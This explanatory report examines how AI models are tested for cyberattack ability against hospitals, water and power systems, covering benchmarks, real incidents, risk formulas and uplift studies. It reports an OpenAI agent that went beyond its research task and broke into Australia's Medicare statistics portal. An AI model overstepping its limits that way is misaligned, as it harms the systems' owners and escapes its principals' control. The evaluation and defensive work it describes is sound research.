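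Short attacks may do less harm. WannaCry infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017, but was halted in under 24 hours. Dameff and colleagues cite an analysis that found no difference in deaths that week. But another study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found a link between WannaCry's impact on a hospital and a higher mortality index for 2017. One day's disruption seems unlikely to explain a worse figure for a whole year, so the affected hospitals may have differed in other ways.

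### What a hospital test would have to represent

An attacker who controls the network that runs a hospital's records and laboratory can delay treatment without any special knowledge of medicine. General hacking tests are therefore more relevant to hospitals than to payment systems, where an attacker may have more to do after breaking in. However, McGlave and colleagues found news reports of diverted ambulances or delayed care in only 31 of the 74 attacks they examined. Journalists will have missed some cases, but the gap is large enough that a tester couldn't assume that every successful break-in would close a hospital.

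Of the factors that public sources say affect the outcome, suppliers come up most often. The American Hospital Association (2025) told a Senate committee that the highest cyber risk to patient data often comes through outside services and software. Health organisations share information about threats through Health-ISAC. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, its head, Denise Anderson, named third parties and old systems as the biggest risk.

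The supplier may not be an obvious one. On November 2, 2026, an incident at a refrigeration company affected the systems controlling cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026). Even a perfect replica of one hospital's own network would not include that company or Synnovis.

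Medical devices are another difficulty, because a hospital can't casually restart a machine that a patient is using. Anderson said that security teams would have to install fixes faster and plan for taking devices offline to install them. Straw and colleagues describe intensive care as often having the densest concentration of such equipment, with networked ventilators, monitors, infusion pumps and dialysis machines. A device can also become useless without being attacked itself, for example when a scanner works but the surgeon can't open the images. Thapa and colleagues make the related complaint that AI security research in general often assumes offline evaluation, while operators have old equipment, must provide continuous service and have little time for testing.

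Small hospitals have fewer people to deal with any of this. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *HSCC Cyber Working Group Q1 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a project to train more security staff, especially for rural providers with few resources. Attacked rural hospitals were also four to seven times further from the nearest hospital not under attack than attacked urban hospitals were, according to one study that Straw and colleagues cite.

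*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that attacked American hospitals were larger and more profitable than the rest, but their IT was no more or less sophisticated. Once attacked, small hospitals seem to fare about the same as larger ones at first. In *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack*, admissions in the first week fell by 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones. The long-term effects are unknown. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, reports that Neprash's team is now starting the first study of them at rural and safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor patients.

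Criminals may have preferred large hospitals because a human team's time is expensive and a large hospital can pay more. If a model can do the work for a few hundred dollars, a hospital with 25 beds might become worth attacking. This is a guess about criminals' behaviour that records from 2016 to 2021 can't confirm or rule out. But a test modelled only on past victims would leave out the hospitals whose risk would rise most if attacks became cheaper.

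The last requirement is to measure harm in patient outcomes. Straw and colleagues want hospitals to treat digital resilience and clinical preparedness as inseparable, which would mean recording what happened to patients as well as servers. Deaths are too rare to measure the harm of a single incident. In a hospital with 100 Medicare patients, Neprash's estimate implies little more than one extra death, too few to distinguish from chance. Delayed results, diverted ambulances and missed treatments are common enough to count, but converting them into deaths requires assumptions that researchers have barely tested.

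All of these estimates also come from attacks in which other hospitals nearby were still working. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, the group's Errol Weiss says he is more worried about "rapid, coordinated outages" across a large area. If every hospital in a county were down, diverting ambulances would not help much, and the death rate would probably be higher than in past attacks.

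### What stands in for a hospital test

None of the prominent public model tests simulates a hospital, a medical device or a health supplier. A less prominent test may do so, and governments may have run others in secret. For now, people who want to judge the risk to hospitals have to rely on general tests.

| Requirement | Closest public test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the network behind records and laboratories | Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network | Clinical software, old equipment and a switch to paper |
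| Shared suppliers | None, since each AISI range covers one organisation | Every other hospital that uses the supplier |
| Medical devices | Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range | Clinical devices and the patients who depend on them |
| Few security staff | Zero Energy, which had no human defenders | Neglected maintenance and the distance to the next hospital |
| Patient outcomes | None | Any measure of delayed or missed care |

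Zero Energy is the most useful of these, because taking over a hospital's network from the inside could be enough to delay treatment. It is much less useful for estimating how long the disruption would last, which seems to matter a great deal for patients.

The health sector's own statements don't fill the gap. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), a bulletin written with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, warned in May that Mythos let non-experts carry out complex attacks. It projected that Chinese firms would match the model within 6 to 12 months, and that unrestricted tools of this kind would spread by mid to late 2026. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't separate evidence, because its key findings are about the model in general and none measures what the model could do to a hospital.

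Hospital executives meanwhile asked for a say in how Anthropic shared its Mythos model. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, a security executive at Corewell Health, a Michigan hospital group, said the group assumed that such capabilities would become widely available. Corewell therefore plans to withstand and recover from attacks as well as prevent them. This fits the evidence on deaths fairly well, since a hospital that can work safely for three weeks using paper records is at less risk from any model.

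Other work in the sector addresses different problems. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) announces a guide to securing the AI that hospitals adopt. The council and Health-ISAC are planning a national exercise, Operation Vital Signs, which would presumably test the sector's response rather than a model, like the Bank of England's exercises.

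### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a real health agency's system. OpenAI was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. No attacker was involved, so this was a case of a model exceeding its instructions rather than misuse.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

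The breach is good evidence that a model can get into a poorly protected government website on its own initiative, but it reveals little about hospitals, because the portal held statistics and no patient's treatment depended on it.

It was more revealing about how a health authority finds out:

- **June 19:** the agent breached the portal.
- **August 12:** by this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a review of past agent runs.
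- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **September 11:** the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of that inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** the agency confirmed that the weakness was real.

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His complaint was reasonable, since the email came 83 days after the breach and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. The incident may also have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

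Services Australia also lost time, even though it has a round-the-clock security centre. OpenAI's message described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. If a developer discovers that its model has been inside a rural hospital's network, the hospital may have no inbox for such reports.

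## How are models tested against power, water and industrial systems?

An attacker who wants to cut off the water usually has to reach the computers that control the pumps, because a water company can keep the taps running without its email and billing systems. In a hospital, by contrast, patients can suffer as soon as it loses its records and laboratory systems. Several public tests now examine whether AI models could reach such pump-control computers, more than have been published for hospital wards or bank payment systems.

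### From the office network to the pumps

A utility is supposed to keep its office network separate from its operational technology (OT) network, with only a few guarded connections between them. *Launched*, which introduces the annual review by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that 81% of the company's assessments found poor separation and only 46% found adequate monitoring of the OT network. The organisations Dragos assesses may not be typical, but these figures suggest that separation gives less protection than it should.

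An intruder who reaches a plant's control systems then faces unfamiliar equipment. Much of the plant runs on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and heaters. Different manufacturers' controllers communicate in different ways, so experience with office computers may not help much. Even if a controller accepts an intruder's command, the command may have no important effect. The controller continually corrects the process it runs, which can undo the change, and protective systems can force the plant back to a safe state.

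The intruder also has to understand the industrial process. Someone who can change a plant's settings may not know which changes would hurt people and which the plant would absorb. People usually learn this by working in the industry for years.

These obstacles protect better against deliberate, lasting damage than against minor disruption. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt service, as Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*.

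### What happened with Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is AISI's cyber range for operational technology (OT). It also has IT sections, which a model must get through to complete the range.

Claude Mythos Preview, the best hacking model at the time, failed this test in April 2026, but AISI explained that it got stuck on the IT sections. Its failure therefore doesn't show that it couldn't attack industrial systems. A model that stopped at that point would get the same result whether or not it understood industrial equipment.

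In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The improvement could have come entirely from better IT skills, rather than from learning to attack industrial equipment. The older version might have completed the industrial part too if testers had started it there.

The model that failed in April was the weaker of the two versions of Mythos Preview that Epoch AI distinguishes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners received the version that passed in May. Anyone reassured by the April failure was therefore relying on a test of a weaker model than the one already in use outside Anthropic.

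Chance may also explain part of the difference. If AISI gave the earlier version ten attempts, as it did on The Last Ones, that version's true success rate could be as high as about 28% even though it never succeeded, by the Wilson rule used earlier. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable models would differ by three successes in ten about a fifth of the time.

Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower was undefended and gave the attacker access from the start. The May result therefore shows that a model can complete an industrial scenario, but not that it could do the same at a working power station with staff in the control room. Zero Energy doesn't answer that question either, because it is a company network despite its name.

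### Tests that start at the equipment

Testers can avoid Cooling Tower's problem by starting the model on the industrial side. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) gave five models network access to four real commercial controllers. The controllers ran simulated processes, such as keeping the liquid in a tank at the right level, so an attack could not damage a real plant. Each model received a description of the process and a harmful condition to bring about, and had up to 100 actions and one hour to do it. A run succeeded only if the condition lasted for 30 seconds. Separate software judged this from records of the process, so a model could not pass by claiming success.

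The models succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31%. In 98 runs, the model never got valid data out of the controller. In another 62, it changed something relevant to the process but couldn't hold the harmful condition for long enough. The remaining five runs failed between these two points. Counting every run in which the controller accepted a command would have given 141 successes, nearly twice as many.

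| Model | Successful runs, of 48 | Controller and process pairings with any success, of 16 | Pairings with success in all three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the models struggled with unfamiliar equipment. On two of the controllers, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 read no data in a combined 72 runs. Success also depended on the industrial process. On the two easier controllers, the four weaker models succeeded in 15 of 24 runs with a single tank, but in only 3 of 24 with four linked tanks.

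With these simplified processes, GPT-5.5 achieved the harmful condition in 38 of the 40 runs (95%) in which it made a relevant change. The other four models did so in 37 of 97 (38%). Most of GPT-5.5's failures therefore came earlier, when it was trying to communicate with the equipment.

Zhou and colleagues left out much of what protects a real plant. The models did not have to break in, and no operators were present to notice a tank filling up. But the researchers counted refusals as failures, so some of the low scores may reflect unwillingness rather than inability. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since GPT-5.5.

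*CritBench* (2026) has 81 tasks set in digital substations, where an electricity grid switches and transforms power. The easier levels mostly involve gathering information, while the harder ones include changing the physical process. The designers set these difficulty levels themselves, but the order fits what Zhou and colleagues found with most of their models.

### What security companies report

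The most alarming public result comes from Booz Allen, the consulting firm behind the Cyber Weapon Index. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. The models started from a break-in at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

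If the laboratory resembles a real site, 16 minutes is very little time for a utility to react. But the significance of a perfect score depends on how hard the objectives were, and moving a piece of equipment is much easier than causing lasting harm with it. The models in *PLCBench* often affected the process and then lost control of it. Booz Allen also has a commercial reason to publicise a result like this, as it does with its index.

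Frenos, another security company, tested planning alone. It gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to plan the steps to a particular objective. Sabin reports that three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%.

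The results vary hugely, and because Frenos did not name the models, outsiders cannot tell whether the weak results came from lack of skill, refusals or something else. The test also involved no equipment, so a plan that satisfied the graders could still fail at the first controller that behaved unexpectedly. The figures probably understate the models' abilities, since Frenos used a fairly simple harness and its chief technology officer thinks a better one would have helped them.

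A person could also use a model as an adviser. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries. This is closer to a test of uplift, meaning how much a model helps a person, than a test of a model working alone.

### Industrial hacking competitions

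Dragos runs an annual capture-the-flag competition on operational technology. More than 1,000 teams entered in October 2025, including CAI, an AI system made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. Nearly all public information about CAI's performance comes from Alias Robotics.

*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished sixth. Only three teams solved more. CAI led the competition between the seventh and eighth hours. The company chose to stop it after 24 of the 48 hours. Before deductions for hints, it then had as many points as the eventual winners had at the same stage.

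The company's claim that CAI was 37% faster than top human teams compares its rate of scoring up to 10,000 points with the average for the top five teams, one of which was very slow. CAI was only about 3% faster than the fastest human team, which was less than ten minutes behind.

The company's accounts also differ on how much people helped. Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025*, a promotional case study, describes a "fully automated mode". According to the paper, CAI was not fully autonomous, because people had to fetch the challenges, submit the answers and give minimal hints. CAI also used every official hint. A later paper on CAI, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), refers to its "dominance" in the Dragos competition and mentions its first place but not its sixth.

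Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence of an ability to attack a utility. Most of the challenges involved examining evidence, such as event logs, recorded network traffic and malicious software. People investigating an attack need those skills at least as much as people preparing one. None of the challenges required keeping a physical process in a dangerous state while a controller tried to correct it.

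### Reconstructing attacks on a model water plant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, has used a language model to attack a model of a water treatment plant, with the aim of improving defences. When a utility learns of an attack elsewhere, it typically receives a written description, and someone has to rebuild the attack to check whether the utility's own defences would stop it. That can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

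In the laboratory's system, ALOHA, a defender enters a description of an attack in plain English. ALOHA uses Claude to reconstruct the attack, then runs it against a copy of the target that is cut off from outside networks. The defender improves the protections and runs the attack again. PNNL tried this on a water treatment platform it manages for CISA, with an attack of more than 100 steps, and reports that the job took three hours.

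Accounts differ slightly on what took three hours. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says the reconstruction took that long, and attributes the comparison with "multiple weeks" to a PNNL estimate. SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* says ALOHA completed the attack sequences in that time. No human team did the same job for comparison, so the time saved is an informed guess, though it is probably large. Kristopher Willis, one of the researchers, told SIGNAL Media that working through one criminal group's leaked manual had once taken 20 to 30 days, and that ALOHA does it in about an hour.

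ALOHA's main limitation as a test of misuse is that it starts with a description of an attack somebody has already devised. The researchers also supplied some ready-made tools. The test therefore shows that a model can carry out a long industrial attack from instructions, but not that it could devise one. Claude did improvise a little. When one of the tools failed, it found another known way to do the same thing, which Loc Truong, the project's leader, described as "outside of what we originally planned". Such improvisation is useful in a sealed laboratory, but it is also a good reason to keep these tests isolated from real systems.

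The model used, in the summer of 2025, was Claude Sonnet 4, so the result underestimates what current models could do. The same speed would help an attacker who had obtained a description of someone else's attack. Truong would like to release ALOHA as open-source software if possible. Willis was reluctant to promise that, mainly because of the approvals required. Neither discussed misuse in the interview, but it seems to be the most important issue to settle before a release.

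### Is process knowledge still a barrier?

Few of the many people who have wanted to damage industrial plants have succeeded. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that they have usually lacked knowledge of the industrial process. It draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty incidents in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached any machinery. In one, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed equipment at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In another, malicious software aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to do the damage.

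If this is right, a model that can explain industrial processes to anyone who asks could make such attacks much more common. Security specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think AI is already making them easier to carry out.

The best real-world evidence comes from an attack on the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The utility was one of several Mexican government organisations that an unknown attacker broke into between December 2025 and February 2026, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had shown no prior interest in operational technology (OT). While surveying the utility's office network, Claude found a gateway to the industrial systems, identified it without being told what it was, and rated it as an important target. The attempt to log in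 failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network.

Dragos concludes from this that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but that they speed up familiar methods and make operational technology (OT) easier to notice for intruders already in the office network. Help Net Security draws a different lesson. It thinks that recognising the gateway and explaining its significance supplied "exactly the ingredient" that had been scarce.

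That seems to go too far. Knowing that a gateway leads to the pumps is useful to an attacker, but making a treatment plant dangerous takes much more knowledge. The attack in Monterrey did not get far enough to show whether the model had it. Dragos's conclusion may be out of date, though, because it rests on what attackers did with the models available last winter. GPT-5.5's 38 successes in *PLCBench* and Booz Allen's laboratory result both came later.

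*PLCBench* is the strongest evidence that models can handle an industrial process, but the researchers told the models which condition to aim for. Frenos also gave its models specific objectives. An attacker at a real plant would have to work out what to aim for, which is the knowledge that is supposed to be scarce. The tests are fairly good evidence that a capable model can pursue a harmful objective in a simple simulated process, but much weaker evidence that it could choose one in an unfamiliar plant.

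A lack of engineering knowledge may never have held attackers back as much as it seems. SANS, a security training organisation, writes that attackers in 2025 were already putting effort into learning how industrial environments work. Help Net Security reports that a group has been interfering with controllers at American water and energy sites since at least March 2026, and that operators saw false data on their screens. US agencies believe the group is linked to Iran. Such interference takes less engineering knowledge than destroying a machine. A state with its own engineers would gain less from a model's advice than a criminal gang with no experience of industrial systems, so models are likely to make the most difference to attackers who used to leave utilities alone.

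### Is government testing too focused on IT?

In May 2026, SecureWorld complained that CAISI focuses largely on IT, though it also called IT "the right starting point". Its article included no response from CAISI.

The criticism looks fair for public tests, although IT tests are still relevant to utilities. An attacker often has to get through an office network to reach the pumps, and Mythos Preview failed at that stage in April. The Department of Energy is also a member of CAISI's taskforce, and the classified American benchmark may include industrial systems. Still, a government that tested only IT could have learned from Cooling Tower in May that a model had completed an industrial attack, but it could not have found out which part had become easier.

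The United States already has some of the facilities needed for this testing. Besides the water plant, PNNL's platforms include a hydroelectric dam and a seaport. Anthropic says the laboratory could provide more realistic testing than an AI company could, and that neither organization could have done the work alone. The ALOHA project is the clearest public example of an energy authority's laboratory working with a frontier developer on attacks against a utility. It measured how quickly defenders could work, although Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, says such work also feeds into the company's safety processes. Anthropic has separately worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, another part of the Department of Energy, on evaluating nuclear risks from AI, rather than whether a model could disrupt the grid.

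Most of the recent public effort involving water and power companies has gone into helping them defend themselves. Sabin describes several initiatives from the White House, AI developers and security organisations to lower the cost of protection and provide resources. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, points out that developers of OT software may lack access to models like Mythos. It recommends extending programmes such as Project Glasswing to these developers, which would let them look for flaws before attackers do.

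## How do testers get from a test score to likely harm?

A test score describes what a model did in a simulation. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 runs against industrial controllers, but nobody can work out from that result how many people would use it against a water company, how often they would succeed or how much the damage would cost. Anyone deciding whether to release the model needs at least a rough estimate of all three. Researchers have published a few methods for making these estimates, and each relies on expert judgement for what the tests don't measure.

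### Looking for the expensive stages

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. It argues that frontier AI is dangerous mainly because it could make the slow, expensive parts of an attack much faster and cheaper. For example, an expert can take months to find an unknown flaw in software, so most criminals can't carry out attacks that depend on one.

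The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven attack types that were common, serious and seemed likely to benefit from AI. For each type, they used records of past breaches and specialists' estimates to identify bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort or skill. They then chose tests aimed at those bottlenecks. The final step is to estimate how much a model would reduce the time, effort or skill needed for each type of attack.

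Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, with 60 days spent on one stage and five on another. A model that halves the work in the long stage saves 30 days, while one that does the short stage perfectly saves only five, even though it might get the higher test score.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests focused on exploiting flaws and neglected other abilities, such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is long out of date. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and related skills but only about 6% of those about exploiting flaws, so a test of exploitation alone would not have measured what it did best. Staying hidden is also the main thing attackers need to do in the ESRB's espionage scenario for banks.

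If the price of an attack falls from $10,000 to $100, more people will presumably try it. The framework doesn't estimate how many, so a cost saving is still not an estimate of harm. The BIS likewise expects falling costs to make attacks easier for less sophisticated actors, but it doesn't quantify the effect.

### A formula for yearly damage

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risk, has tried to supply the missing numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. All nine use the same formula:

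expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers estimate these numbers first for attackers who get no useful help from AI, then for attackers who have a model of a given ability, and the difference is the risk that AI adds.

The nine scenarios range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. In two of them, a well-resourced group cuts off electricity by attacking a power company, one regional and the other much larger. Banks and hospitals are grouped in one broad category of targets with money or valuable data. The researchers measure all harm in dollars, which makes the scenarios comparable but suits hospitals badly, because a patient's death would count only through its financial cost.

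An average can also hide a small chance of a very large loss. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), therefore also allows for results expressed as the chance that a year's damage exceeds a set sum.

### A ransomware case, worked through

Murray and colleagues publish their full workings for one scenario, in which criminal gangs of about ten people hold medium-sized companies to ransom. The companies have 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, as a small hospital might. The figures below are for a world without AI.

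**Attackers.** The researchers start with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who work with suppliers of ransomware. They estimate what share are gangs of the right size, attack companies of this size and work the way the scenario assumes. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

The researchers settle on 200 attempted attacks a year for each gang, after estimating the number with three rough methods. A gang has enough staff time for about 150 attempts a year, records of past attacks suggest 350, and a gang that wants one paid ransom a month would need 400. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the researchers later calculate a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, the two estimates would rise to roughly 550 and 625.

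The attack has nine steps that might fail, and the gang has to complete all of them. The estimated chance of completing each step ranges from 50% to 90%, and multiplying the nine estimates gives a 6.4% chance that the attack succeeds.

**Damage.** Recovery costs a victim about $650,000. The average ransom is about $550,000, but only 30% of victims pay, so ransoms add an average of $165,000 per successful attack. The total is about $800,000.

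The result is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

As a check, the researchers scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all attackers and got about $600 million a year, fairly close to an outside estimate of $813 million in ransoms paid worldwide in 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, so the check provides little evidence about the rest.

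The researchers then prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security specialists and estimate the same inputs for gangs with unrestricted access to the best AI of autumn 2025. Nine out of ten simulated values fell within these ranges:

| Input | Best guess without AI | Range with AI | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 4 to 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 71 to 588 | 8 |
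| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $280,000 to $1.8 million | 7 |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $190,000 to $1.1 million | 6 |
| Total yearly damage | $102 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion | 200 |

Doubling any of the four factors in the formula doubles the total, so the factors with the widest ranges matter most. In Claude's estimates, the chance of success has the widest range, followed by the number of gangs. Across all nine scenarios, however, Murray and colleagues found that fixing any one factor would leave much of the uncertainty, and that no single factor consistently drove the increase from AI.

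When the researchers compared averages, AI increased the risk in this scenario. The most likely total with AI was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million without it, but the two figures were calculated differently. The $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

The chance of success is also the input that hacking tests inform most, but a test score doesn't measure it directly. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and using 30% in place of 6.4% would raise the yearly damage to $480 million. But that test range had a planted route and no defenders, and the model started inside the network. The 6.4% is meant to cover real companies, some of which would notice the attack.

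Even so, modest help from a model could matter a great deal, because improvements at each step multiply. If AI raised a gang's chance of success at each of the nine steps by a tenth, its overall chance would rise from 6.4% to about 15%. If a defender then halved the gang's chance at one step, the overall chance would fall to about 7.5%.

### Who supplies the numbers?

Nobody has measured how a higher benchmark score changes the number of ransomware attacks, so any estimate of AI's effect relies on judgement. Murray and colleagues used Claude and also approached 43 human cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed to take part. These experts looked at tasks from two hacking benchmarks and estimated what each input would be if criminals had a model that could solve those tasks. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

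The experts' discussion showed that some of the inputs depend little on hacking skill, so a model could be very good at hacking without changing them. Some experts thought that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business is getting established criminals to accept you. One ransomware supplier had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected new gangs to manage without a supplier. A gang might also limit how often it attacks to avoid attracting the police, and the size of a ransom depends heavily on what the victim can afford.

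The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario above, so the researchers had only Claude's estimates for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates of probabilities were close to the experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

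Claude's answers also implied that AI would reduce the risk in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude said this was because AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. That is possible, but the researchers think part of the drop occurred because Claude gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. The results for power companies also come from Claude alone, so they deserve less weight than the ransomware case.

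A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post about this work, questioned the whole approach, suggesting that testers instead describe a new model to the experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do in a year. The commenter thought this would be more accurate, especially for a model like Mythos Preview, whose likely impact is hard to judge from its benchmark scores.

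The commenter may well be right about accuracy, but the formula helps experts see why they disagree. If two experts give direct answers of $50 million and $5 billion, they can use it to find out that one expects ten gangs and the other expects a thousand. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing their figures, and they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The figures are also old. The best model in the study could do only about half of one benchmark's tasks, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

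### Defenders and safeguards

The formula includes the defences a typical victim already has, but not the changes defenders would make once attacks increased. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That seems fair for the next year or two, particularly for a hospital that takes months to replace its systems. It is less convincing over a longer period, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own security flaws.

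The models also treat each step of an attack as a complete success or complete failure. In practice, security teams often stop an attack after the intruder has taken some files but before anything shuts down. A score for completing a cyber range has the same weakness.

The estimate also leaves out safeguards, because the researchers assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If only a quarter of attackers got that access, the estimated risk from that model would fall by three quarters.

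In practice, the reduction would probably be smaller. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can share or sell the method, so one success may let hundreds of other people misuse the model. Attackers who fail can also download a different model and remove its safeguards.

Testers need a separate safeguard test to find out how many attackers would get through. The tester leaves the protections on, poses as a malicious user and tries to get harmful help. Useful measurements include how often this works, how much time and skill it takes, and whether a method works for many requests or only one. A thorough test would also check whether the developer notices the attempt and closes the account, and how often the model refuses legitimate security staff.

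A safeguard that held for a month of testing may fail the day after someone invents a new way around it. Rodriguez and colleagues write that DeepMind periodically attacks its own safeguards again for this reason. Capability results don't go out of date in this way, because once a model has broken into a simulated network, later tests can only add to what it is known to be able to do.

A low score in a capability test means the model probably can't do the damage. A good result in a safeguard test offers a different kind of reassurance, because the model can do the damage and safety depends on the safeguards continuing to work.

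### Testing people who use a model

Most of the tests in the earlier sections measured a model working alone. A human uplift study measures what people can do with a model's help. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, but let only one group use the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Meta included a study of this general kind in CyberSecEval 3, its 2024 set of security tests.

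Testing a model alone can easily give a different result from an uplift study. A model that gets stuck halfway through an attack will fail alone, but it might greatly help a person who can get it past the difficult part. Uplift studies are a better guide to how much a competent criminal would gain, while what a novice could achieve is better estimated by testing the model alone.

Uplift studies would improve the SaferAI estimates more than another benchmark would, because they measure the change in success directly, but they are expensive. If 10% of volunteers complete an attack without a model and 20% do with one, a standard formula shows that a study would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy 12 times for a few thousand dollars. Asking 400 people with some hacking skill to spend several days on a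 simulated network would cost far more, and a newer model might be out before they finished.

Some of the most important attackers will never take part in an uplift study. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic study of a leading state's best hackers attacking espionage targets. Researchers also can't run an uplift study on a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can ask experts to imagine such a model.

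### When one failure causes others

The SaferAI formula adds up the damage from separate attacks. This works reasonably well for a gang that attacks one company at a time, but poorly for an attack on a laboratory company that serves several hospitals or a cloud provider that serves dozens of banks.

Thapa and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, designed their August 2026 review around this problem. They divide the risk that frontier AI poses to critical infrastructure into five dimensions and ask a question about each. The last column of the table compares those questions with the public tests in this field.

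| Dimension | Question | Coverage by public model tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What new abilities does AI give attackers and defenders? | Good for attackers, through hacking tests |
| Infiltration pathways | How could attackers get in through data, models or AI suppliers? | Little, since the main tests target ordinary networks |
| Cross-system propagation | How would a failure spread to other organisations? | None, since each range covers one organisation |
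| Control authority | Who controls the outcome once a system is compromised? | Little, since the ranges have no staff |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect, contain and recover from the failure? | None, though regulators' exercises cover part of it |

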